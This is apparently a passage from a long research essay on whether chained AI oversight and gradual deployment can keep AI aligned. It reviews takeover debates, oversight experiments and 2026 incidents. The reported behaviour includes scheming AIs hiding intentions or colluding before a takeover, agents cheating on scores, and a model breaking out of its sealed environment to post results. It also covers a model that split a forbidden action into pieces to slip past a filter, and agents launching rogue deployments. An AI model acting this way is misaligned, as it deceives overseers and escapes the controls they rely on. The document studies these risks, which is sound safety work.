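One critic replied that two situations can differ only in ways that do not matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic argued that Yudkowsky's argument shows that developers have to generalise from AIs that cannot take over to AIs that can, but not that they will probably fail. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that this difference obviously matters, because an AI that can take over has a reason to try, which weaker systems mostly lack.

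Which of them is right depends on whether the AI behaved well earlier because it had no wish to take over or because it expected people to catch it if it tried. Ordinary tests can give the same results in both cases.

*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a question posted on LessWrong, collects objections from the book's reviewers. ("FOOM" is a nickname for a sudden leap to superintelligence.) The philosopher William MacAskill relies on a distinction that Christiano had drawn. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try but, unlike Yudkowsky, thinks they can learn about it from earlier experiments and failures. Another reviewer, Clara Collier, thought the book assumes that work on today's AI is irrelevant because superintelligence will be so different.

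Bensinger replied that the book's claim is that such work is insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill then asked how anyone could be so sure of that, given that the work might include help from roughly human-level AI and extra time gained by keeping AI systems under control. He has put the risk of AI takeover at 1–10%, depending on the definition, and considers that enormously important. The line between before and after is a good reason to doubt that tests will carry over, but it doesn't by itself justify near-certainty that they won't.

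### Whether a dangerous AI would give itself away

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last and with slightly more responsibility, so he rejects the idea of a single line. In his version of the story, one Bob does an intern's job, a later one manages a team, and others become mayor of a town and governor of a province before any Bob rules the country. For disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly, although AI systems do nothing else perfectly. Barak thinks it far more likely that larger and larger failures would come first. People might still ignore those failures, but they would have had many chances to act on them.

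Barak expects that if AI is on course to cause human extinction, the harm from earlier failures will grow exponentially, much as capabilities do. If the worst accident became ten times deadlier each year, one that killed a hundred people would come about eight years before one that killed everyone, which would be plenty of warning. But the pattern fits accidents better than takeover, because an AI that plans to take over has a reason to avoid small harms that would make people shut it down.

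Even if progress is gradual, how much warning people get from such an AI depends on how long it waits before attempting a takeover. Suppose the chance of success rises steadily from 10% to 100% over ten generations. An AI that tries at 10% will probably fail, and people will learn from the attempt. If it waits until 90%, it will probably succeed, and people will have seen nothing wrong in the previous eight generations.

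Barak doubts that AI systems would be so patient. An early model would need hidden goals, would have to care about nothing except taking over, and would have to identify so closely with later models that it left the takeover to them. He also expects many copies of AI systems and many competing companies, which makes it more likely that some AI will act too soon. If ten AI systems scheme independently and each has a 5% chance of giving itself away, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

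Greenblatt asked whether Barak would change his mind if scheming AIs were allies, each content to let another take over. Developers could then catch only the schemers that are bad at hiding, and what they learned might not apply to the ones that hide well. Greenblatt thinks researchers will probably be able to study scheming in advance, but that the work could easily go badly, especially if AI is improving very quickly. Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the hardest problems to study, but still expected useful results from current and upcoming models.

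Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, agrees with Barak that progress will be fairly continuous. But he expects it to be too fast for any AI to take over its company's data centre and get caught before another takes over for good. If he expected several such failed takeovers, he would think people had several chances to learn to control AI that powerful. Like Gillen, he worries that each model could look better aligned than the last while the flaws that tests miss get worse.

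Even when developers see a problem, they may learn little from it. One commenter described a cycle in which a company notices bad behaviour but puts too little effort into understanding it. Once the behaviour starts to annoy customers or slow the company's own work, the company applies a partial fix because it can't wait for a real solution. The fix makes the model usable but its remaining misalignment harder to detect, and the company moves on to a larger model. A co-author of Barak's research on scheming likewise expects the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero by default, and expects this to look like progress.

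Barak agrees that current alignment methods won't be good enough for much more capable systems and that researchers will need new methods. He disagrees mainly about whether people would notice in time that the methods were failing. A public record of AI failures could provide some evidence if it included how severe each failure was and whether developers found the cause or only stopped the behaviour. If failures grew steadily more serious and developers kept finding their causes, that would support Barak's view. If reports of failures suddenly dropped off, the evidence would be ambiguous.

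### The sharp left turn

In a 2022 essay about what he called the sharp left turn, Soares gave a reason to expect the fixes to fail. He predicted that at some point an AI's abilities would begin to work well far outside the situations it had trained on, and that its alignment would not extend as far. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes. When their descendants became generally intelligent, they could do things no ape had ever needed to do, such as build rockets. But they did not adopt the aim of passing on their genes, and many use contraception.

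Soares also explained why abilities should carry over better than aims. An engineer with a mistaken theory of bridges will find out when a bridge falls down, so real-world failures correct bad reasoning. Nothing similar corrects an AI whose aims differ slightly from its designers'. In the terms of the earlier debate about corrigibility, alignment may lack the basin of attraction that competence has.

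Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that human evolution is a poor guide. Natural selection could not pass on what an animal learned during its life, so each generation started almost from nothing. When people began to hand knowledge down through culture, they stopped losing most of what they learned, and their abilities grew extremely fast. AI training already retains what a model learns, so Pope saw no reason to expect a similar jump. MacAskill adds that engineers have many tools for shaping an AI's aims that evolution lacked. Bensinger accepts this, but doubts that the tools are good enough. He sees evolution as an example of how an intelligent mind's aims can depend only loosely on what its training rewarded.

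Some sympathetic readers were not persuaded either. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a review by Scott Alexander, who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a single AI that goes from harmless to frightening too fast for anyone to notice. He admits he has never understood why they think this, and refers his readers to Soares's essay.

Pope's reply is stronger against the idea of a sudden jump in ability than against Soares's claim about aims. An AI's abilities could spread to new fields gradually, over several years, and its alignment could still fail to follow. A step-by-step argument depends mainly on whether good behaviour extends as far beyond training as competence does. Researchers can measure both in current models, but only in situations that are safe to test.

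### Whether useful abilities come before dangerous ones

MacAskill's main complaint about the book is that it skips the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. In that period, people would have huge amounts of AI labour to help them align the next models, and would learn much more about what the first superintelligent systems will be like. Like Clymer, he pictures people and each generation of AI working together to align the next, slightly better one.

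Bensinger expects people and weak AI to make almost no progress on alignment if companies race ahead. He thinks alignment needs a new understanding of intelligence, and that an AI clever enough to provide it would probably also be clever enough to notice that its own aims differ from people's. He compares a slow takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

Gradual progress is an advantage only if AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes able to take over. Suppose an AI becomes useful when its time horizon reaches 200 hours and able to take over at 1,600 hours. That is three doublings, so on METR's trend people would have about eleven months of useful and fairly safe help, and slower progress would give them longer. If the thresholds were reversed, people would spend those eleven months with an AI that could take over but couldn't help them, and slower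 progress would prolong that period too. MIRI's critic of OpenAI argues that nobody knows where the two thresholds are, how far apart they are, or whether they really differ.

There may also be several thresholds. Barak expects dangerous abilities in hacking and biological weapons to arrive at different times, and expects people to use AI to improve their defences as each one arrives. In the discussion of *Continuity assumptions*, Kulveit said he would aim for a world in which no single AI can ever kill everyone. A reader replied that defences would then have to stay ahead of engineered diseases, attacks on power grids, hostile use of military hardware and many other threats. Some defences may be technically harder than the attacks. Defenders also have to obey laws and win people's trust, while an AI that has escaped human control does neither. For example, the military might refuse to let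 even a trustworthy AI inspect the computers that control nuclear weapons.

### Whether people can choose a slower takeoff

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that building AGI sooner could make the takeoff slower. His reason is "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that AI developers could use all at once. If companies stopped training larger models for five years while chip makers kept improving their products, the first company to resume could take advantage of five years of hardware progress in one jump. Supporters of this view add that a month of safety research is more useful during takeoff than before it, because researchers can experiment on systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

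MacAskill slightly favors faster progress now for similar reasons, though he says he often changes his mind. He also wants to slow progress later, when AI automates AI research. His best guess is that full automation would produce three to five years of progress in one year. Applied to METR's current trend, that would mean a doubling every three to five weeks.

A critic objected that the speed of a takeoff depends mostly on the technology, so a company that hurries might bring the danger closer without slowing the takeoff. Another reader estimated that a pause might gain six months now but lose three months later. On those figures, a pause is worthwhile unless a later month is worth more than twice as much as an early one. A later month might be worth that much if the later systems can help with alignment before they become dangerous. If they become dangerous first, the later months could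 easily be worth less.

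## Experiments on chains of supervision, training and tasks

Researchers can use small models to test several of the questions disputed so far, such as whether a flaw grows when one model trains the next, or whether several short steps work better than one long one. The experiments use simple tasks, and most measure ability instead of alignment. They still give some evidence about when errors build up, because some chains got steadily worse and others ran for a long time without trouble.

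### A chain calculated from single games

Engels and colleagues based their estimates of chained oversight on four games between language models. In Mafia, villagers try to work out which of them is a killer. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third decides who is right. In the hidden-code game, one model puts a malicious function into a program and another inspects the code. In the war game, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays a monitor trying to stop it, and a third decides what happens.

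The team gave each model two ratings per game, one as an overseer and one as an opponent, and chose the ratings that best fitted the results. If the opponent's rating is *d* points higher, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)). In debate and the war game, models with greater general capability were better overseers but hardly better opponents, which is encouraging for oversight. In the hidden-code game, they improved more as attackers than as overseers, but only because more of their malicious functions worked. The working ones were no harder to spot.

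To calculate a chain's chance of success, the team divided the gap in general ability into equal steps and multiplied together the overseer's chances of winning at each step. This produced the earlier figures for a 400-point gap, 51.7% in debate and 9.4% in the war game, along with 13.5% in Mafia and 10.0% in the hidden-code game. All four figures assume the number of steps that gives the highest chance of success. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas an overseer who plays at random almost never wins the other games.

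Two invented games show why the best number of steps varies. In both, a model gains one rating point in either role for each extra point of general ability, and the final opponent is 500 points more capable than the first overseer. In the hard game, that opponent's rating is 300 points above the overseer's. In the easy game, the rules favour overseers so strongly that it is 500 points below. The formula gives these chances that the whole chain succeeds:

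| Steps | Hard game | Easy game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 18% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 16% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 11% | 97.2% |
| 10 | 3% | 95.9% |

In the hard game, taking two steps replaces one contest that the overseer wins 15% of the time with two that it wins 43% of the time each. More steps make each contest easier. But the overseer loses 24% of the time even to an opponent of equal ability, so every step carries at least that risk. This is the fixed risk per step from the earlier discussion of step size. In the easy game, the overseer loses to an equal only 0.3% of the time, so a third step is still worth taking. Engels and colleagues prove that if the rules favour neither side, a single step is best, however large the gap in ability.

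So a developer who wants a long chain first needs a form of oversight in which the overseer almost always beats an equally capable opponent. Even the easy game would be too risky to play often. If a developer had to complete a new three-step chain every year, with a 97.6% chance of success each time, the chance of having had no failures would fall below half in the 29th year.

The team calculated all of these figures by multiplying results from single games and never ran a whole chain. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but the team warns that real steps may depend on each other in ways that increase or reduce errors. It also assumes that a model that loses to its overseer becomes a trustworthy overseer. The opponents in the games misbehaved because they were instructed to, and losing did not change them. A developer who catches a misaligned model still has to align it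 before using it as an overseer.

### Amplification with a program in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues ran complete chains in their 2018 experiments on iterated amplification, using five tasks. One was the puzzle about repeated moves described earlier. The others were finding the distance between two points in a network, tracing a point in a branching diagram back to its root, finding a variable's value after a series of assignments, and adding up a function over every input that matched a pattern. A short program split each question into easier ones. A second model learned to imitate the program, and the main model learned from the combined answers to the easier questions, without being given the correct answers.

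Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed far less outside help, using tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

This result addresses one worry about the method by showing that a model can learn correct answers without an outside score, even when its training targets keep changing because they depend on its own earlier answers. However, the conditions were very favourable. The program never split a question badly, so correct answers to the easy questions guaranteed correct answers to the hard ones. The model also kept practising easy questions while it learned hard ones, which gave it repeated chances to correct early mistakes.

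A person would sometimes choose the wrong subquestions or combine the answers badly, and the experiments don't show how such errors would spread. OpenAI planned to use real people later. The Ought trial that Wentworth called unsuccessful came closer to this.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In iterated amplification, the team that trains a model is more capable than the model's predecessor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a teacher that is weaker than its student. They trained a large language model on labels from a smaller one, which were often wrong. They then measured how far the larger model closed the gap between the smaller model's score and the score it would have reached with correct labels. For example, if the smaller model scores 60%, and the larger one scores 70% after training on its labels and 80% after training on correct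 labels, the larger model has closed half the gap.

Students nearly always did better than their teachers, but how much better depended on the task. On standard language tests, the largest students often closed more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students could close over 40% of the gap when the teacher was only a little smaller, but almost none of it when the teacher was much smaller. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, usually closing about 10% of the gap. That task is the closest of the three to alignment, since developers use such predictions to train chatbots to behave as people want.

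The team also tested a chain in which the smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a still larger one, which taught the largest. On chess puzzles this worked clearly better than having the smallest model teach the largest directly. It helped only a little on the language tests and not at all on predicting people's preferences. This fits the earlier point about step size, because chess was the only task where teaching got much worse as the gap between models widened.

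Changing the training method helped more than adding steps. When the team rewarded students for being confident in their own answers, even where these contradicted the teacher, the largest student with the weakest teacher closed nearly 80% of the gap on the language tests, up from about 25%. Without this change, students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the student was far more capable than the teacher, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's errors. Larger students copied fewer of these errors, which is a hopeful sign for chains in which each model is larger than the last.

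Newer work reverses the chess result. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers, then used it to teach models up to 28 times its size. The student attempted each problem, and the teacher scored every word or word fragment in the attempt. The smallest teacher solved 39.8% of the test problems, and its largest student solved 77.7%.

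In their chains, each student became the next teacher, through up to five sizes of model. All eight chains did slightly worse than direct teaching by the smallest model. With the main training method, the largest model reached 76.8% at the end of a chain and 77.7% with direct teaching. A medium-sized model reached between 70.0% and 71.3% with a chain and 72.7% with direct teaching. The test had about 6,300 problems, so chance could typically shift the difference between two scores by a little under one point. Chance could explain any one of the shortfalls but is less likely to explain all eight, although the chains were not fully independent because some shared their early stages.

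The intermediate teachers also had better scores than the original one. The second model in the chain solved 53.0% of the problems, 13 points more than its teacher, yet its student did worse than a student taught directly by the original teacher. Bao and colleagues suggest that each transfer may lose some of what the original teacher learned from correct answers. If something similar happens with alignment, each overseer in a chain could score better than the last on its own tests but pass on less of what matters.

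A teacher's scores can also mislead. In runs where a student's accuracy peaked and then fell, its teacher's score kept rising. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could see the decline and use the best version from each stage as the next teacher. In a chain of systems whose work nobody can check, developers would not know which version was best.

How the student learned mattered more than the number of steps. When the largest model first copied solutions written by the smallest teacher, it fell to roughly the teacher's level. Later teaching did not undo the drop, and the model ended up 19.4 points lower than without the copying. As with DAgger in the driving example, advice on the student's own attempts worked much better than recordings of the teacher's attempts.

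### Training on a predecessor's output

Each of those students already had knowledge from earlier training on large amounts of text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model instead learns the whole task from its predecessor's output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, they found that successive models reflect the original data less and less accurately, a process they call model collapse. Rare kinds of data disappear first, and later the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

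This can happen even if every model learns perfectly. Suppose one document in a thousand describes a rare disease, and each model trains on 1,000 documents that the previous model wrote. There is a 37% chance that the first batch never mentions the disease, in which case no later model can learn about it. The chance that mentions of it disappear within ten generations is about 84%. In a chain of AI systems, the rare item might be the right response to an unusual emergency, and it could vanish with almost no effect on average test scores.

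The team also trained a small language model on encyclopaedia articles and then trained each new generation on text generated by the one before, and the models got worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a fifth-generation model continued with text about a work translated into more than 100 languages. When the team included a random tenth of the original articles in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. The team also trained those models for twice as long, which may explain part of the improvement.

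In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small models on children's stories. In one version, the stories each model generated replaced the previous training data. In the other, they were added to a growing collection that always included the original stories. The models got steadily worse at predicting real stories when the data was replaced, but stayed as good or improved slightly when it accumulated.

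The growing collection is larger, which might have explained the result. To check, the team gave later generations an equally large set containing only new machine-written stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose each generation fits a straight line to noisy points that the previous one produced. If new data replace old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after 100 generations is 100 times the first generation's error. If the data are all machine-made but their quantity grows with each generation, generation *i* adds 1/*i* of the first error. The total after 100 generations is about 5.2 times the first error, and it still grows without limit. If the original data and everything since stay in the collection, generation *i* adds at most about 1/*i*² of the first error, and the total never exceeds about 1.6 times that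 error, however long the chain. As with the endless chains described earlier, the outcome depends on whether the sum is finite.

Models can lose rare details even when the old data is kept. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates pictures of faces, errors still grew, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. Faces from later generations still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer had glasses or other accessories.

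Later work mostly agrees that the remedy for model collapse is to keep real data in the training mix. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that a high enough share of real data in each generation keeps models stable. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes a proof that even a small fixed share limits how far the models can drift from the original data. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers have argued that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training. Companies that keep their human-written data therefore have less reason to fear collapse than the first results suggested.

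A chain of overseers could use the same remedy by keeping a set of human judgements and training every generation on it. This would help with the kinds of cases that people had judged, but less with work that no person understands, because there would be no original human data about it to keep.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can also carry habits that nobody would notice by reading it. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then train another model on the rest. When they ask this second model for its favourite animal, the answer is sometimes also cats.

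If traits spread this easily, a misaligned system could pass on its aims through data that looked harmless to every inspector. But in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is fragile, at least in models that anyone can download. It appeared when they used LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was usually strongest with medium-sized add-ons, and it disappeared when they trained the whole network.

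The effect also depended on the opening instructions. One student learned from numbers produced by a model that favored wolves. When the test used the same opening instructions as the training, up to 50% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. With no opening instructions, about 13% did, compared with 9% before training. This is reassuring about how far such traits spread, but it also means that a tester who changed the instructions would have missed most of the effect.

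It is unclear how much this applies to commercial models. Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its customisation service works. The experiments also cover only one teacher and one student. They do not measure whether a trait fades or grows when that student teaches another, so they give no estimate of *L* in the drift equation.

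### Repeated self-improvement

*SAHOO*, which presents the set of safeguards that measures how far a system has moved from its starting point, reports one of the few attempts to measure drift over many rounds. One fairly small model made up to 20 rounds of improvements on each of 189 tasks. Its scores rose by 18% on programming and 17% on mathematics, but only 4% on questions designed to catch common misconceptions.

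The team also set rules for the model in each type of task. Over repeated rounds of improvement, the model never broke them in programming or mathematics, where software can easily check things like whether a program is valid. It broke them 170 times in the questions about misconceptions, where answers are harder to check, and more than half of these violations were invented facts.

The measured drift rose during the first few rounds, then levelled off, and on average stayed below the team's limit. The safeguards stopped work on any task whose drift went over that limit, so this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. The model also worked on each task separately, so the process was more like redrafting an answer 20 times than building 20 successors. The paper gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled down before the last round, 27.5% and 91.5%. Its numbers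 are best taken as a rough first measurement.

### Long tasks and the million-move puzzle

A long task is another kind of chain, because each action starts from the situation that earlier actions created. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports that language models working alone on the Towers of Hanoi go wrong after a few hundred moves at most. Other researchers had found that models can fail at long tasks even when given a correct plan. One reason is that a model's output becomes less reliable as the record of its earlier work grows.

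The voting system that finished the puzzle avoided this by giving each call to the model only the overall strategy, the present position and the last move. An answer won once it was three votes ahead. Suppose each answer is independently right 99% of the time and all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. A wrong answer then gets three votes ahead first about once in 970,000 moves, and the system has about a 34% chance of completing the puzzle's 1.05 million moves without a mistake. With a required lead of four, a wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99%, so a small increase in checking can make up for a large increase in length.

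The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the team tried to reduce correlated errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In the long answers, the model had usually become confused and was repeating itself. The system discarded overlong and misformatted answers instead of trying to repair them. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

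The researchers had told the model the winning strategy in advance, so the experiment tested whether the model could carry out a plan, not find one. The experiment also needed a task that could be split into pieces small enough for two correct answers to match exactly. Two good arguments about whether an AI system is safe would almost never match word for word, so voting on them would require a judge to decide whether they agreed.

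### One link with an objective score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from a research programme run by Anthropic, tested whether AI systems could make other models better aligned, which none of the experiments above did. Each automated researcher, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one of ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour and received a score. It then kept trying to improve on that score for up to two days.

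The score combined three to five public tests, and a method got zero if it failed to improve even one of them. The team also kept one test secret for each behaviour and had another AI hold probing conversations with the finished models. On all ten secret tests, the agents' top-scoring methods beat the untrained model. They also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all the conversations and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents tried to improve only one test, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

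The best methods also did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on the seven behaviours for which people submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and each winning method was the best of about 150.

The team rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but its tests could fail to detect a drop of around ten points. The models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A developer who accepted a loss of that size at every step would soon have a much less useful system, as in the earlier example of models that each score slightly below the last.

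The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually they reran the same method, hoping for a lucky score. Some tried to disguise forbidden training data, and one planned how to defend its choice if a reviewer objected. The monitor caught these attempts afterwards, and none produced a winning method. The team notes that its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder to hide their cheating might have had more success.

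In this main experiment the researcher was far more capable than the model it repaired. In a chain of successors, the less capable model would have to repair the more capable one, and a smaller trial came closer to this. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an unfinished version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% in the probing conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

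This is probably the closest any experiment has come to one link of a handoff, and the result is encouraging. But the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, so the trial did not start with a misaligned system. Sonnet 5 also tried more than 50 solutions against the same kind of conversation that produced the final score, which probably inflated its best result somewhat. The team did not test whether the improvement in its methods would survive long further training on other tasks.

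Chen and colleagues expect alignment work to slow down as the flaws get harder to find. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour to test. But some flaws may appear only after an AI has worked independently for days, and testing one idea could then take a week. Capabilities might improve faster than alignment just because capabilities experiments produce results sooner.

### What the stable chains had in common

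The chains that worked all had something to guide them besides the previous system's output. The amplification experiments used a program that always split questions correctly. The story-writing models had the original stories, and without these the same kind of model got worse with every generation. The million-move puzzle relied on a correct strategy combined with votes whose errors were mostly independent.

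The chess chain looks like an exception, since the larger models improved even though only a weaker model taught them. They could improve because they already knew something about chess from earlier training, and the weak teacher's labels helped bring that knowledge out. An alignment chain might work the same way if stronger models already understand better what people want. However, a model can understand what people want without trying to do it, and students made the least progress on the one task about people's preferences.

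The experiments can't separate the benefit of a guide from the benefit of a task that is easy to check. Researchers can supply a correct guide only for tasks where they know what counts as correct, so the successful chains also had the work that was easiest to check. As Bowkis and colleagues argue, the most dangerous mistakes in a handoff would come from research that is hard to judge.

Nobody has yet run a chain in which each system judges whether the next is trustworthy and then hands over the job of judging. In the student-teacher experiments, teachers passed on skill at chess, mathematics or language tests. None of these experiments put a model that was really trying to deceive its overseer into the middle of a chain to see whether later systems noticed or inherited its aims. The training chains also ran for only about ten generations at most. The earlier table of drifting errors suggests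 that chains of that length can look much the same whether their errors are shrinking or growing.

The trial with Claude Sonnet 5 could be the first step in such a test. The repaired version of Opus 4.8 would then repair an unfinished version of a stronger model, which would do the same for the next, and people outside the chain would write new test conversations for each generation. For comparison, Sonnet 5 could try to repair the last model directly. If the chain did no better, as happened with the mathematics students, the intermediate systems would add risk without any benefit.

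## What deployed systems show about judging one step at a time

Companies already judge AI systems one step at a time. They approve an agent's actions individually while it works, and they approve each new model partly because it resembles the last. Several incidents in 2026 tested both practices.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how an unreleased model behaved when some of the company's staff began using it. The model could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. On long tasks, it behaved badly in several ways that OpenAI's usual tests had missed.

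In one case, staff told the model to report its results only in the company's chat system. The model instead followed the rules of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to post results openly. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sealed environment, then posted the results. In another case, a filter blocked the model from accessing other systems' private solutions to a problem, so the model split the forbidden action into pieces that the filter did not detect.

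Like many safety controls, that filter judged actions one at a time. Each piece looked acceptable, although nobody would have approved the whole sequence. Such checks are also harder to use on long tasks. If a check wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, the user has about a 2% chance of seeing a false alarm on a task of 20 actions, but will see about five on a task of 5,000 and may start approving everything.

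OpenAI paused access and rebuilt its safeguards. A new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions so far and can pause the session and prompt the user to review it. The company also turned the failures into tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

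OpenAI presents this as a success for gradual deployment, consistent with the continuity argument it published in 2025. Use was limited at first, people were watching, and the company could withdraw the model, fix it and try again.

The case also shows how little the earlier models' behavior had revealed, because those models stopped and went back to the user when they met a barrier. Suppose each attempt to get out of a sealed environment has a 0.1% chance of working. A model that gives up after three attempts gets out about 0.3% of the time, and one that makes 1,000 attempts gets out about 63% of the time. Developers who had seen only the first model might conclude that the environment was secure or that the model respected its limits, and either conclusion could be wrong.

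These two readings are compatible, because people can recover from a failure they didn't predict if they notice it and can undo it. Noticing was fairly easy here, since the model described how it was getting round the filter, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. Undoing the public post was harder. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This hardly matters when the post describes a trick that speeds up the training of a small model, but it would matter a great deal if the post contained instructions that could help someone build a weapon.

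### When safety rests on weakness

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment at "low", up from "very low" in February. It argues in part that the models probably can't hide sophisticated misbehaviour, and that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left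 out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report.

METR had already found something similar when it studied AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the agents could start small "rogue deployments" to pursue aims of their own, but were for now too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage.

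A model's weakness is a good reason to worry less about it today, but a poor base case for a chain of safety arguments about its successors, because developers are working to make models more capable. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of trying to cause a catastrophe and a 1% chance of succeeding if it tries, so the risk is 0.05%. Its successor has had the same alignment training and is just as likely to try, but would succeed half the time. The risk is now 2.5%, fifty times higher, and comparing only how well aligned the two models are would not reveal the increase.

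The earlier model's clean record is also much weaker evidence about its successor, because the successor may be better at hiding bad intentions. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

A developer can still rely on its models' weakness for a while if it knows which abilities would undermine the argument and stops when a model acquires one. This requires measuring those abilities accurately. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

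### Stopping between steps

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons for the pause. OpenAI's agents had gone out of bounds in the Hugging Face incident, and there was early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until smaller ones had produced more evidence of alignment.

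According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety framework had already committed the company to pausing development if a model reached that level of hacking ability, and the company had never before paused any development over safety. A threshold set in advance, like Gandhi's limit on pills, does not depend on how attractive the next step looks at the time.

The company also tightened its rules for responding to alarms. If monitoring found a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

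A month later, a model in training gained limited access to the internet. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) recounts that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for another two and a half hours. The system that should have shut it down automatically had failed, according to *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (Forkast, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

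During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI wants these documents to become full safety cases, but considers that a distant goal because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November, frontier training had no live internet access and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

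These changes directly address the September failure, but they mostly concern containment, which engineers can test by attacking it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's strongest models, when set to look for weaknesses, found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. No comparable test can establish whether a model would misuse a way out in a situation that mattered. Pachocki's warning that monitoring is getting harder also applies, because a fast stop helps only after something has raised an alarm.

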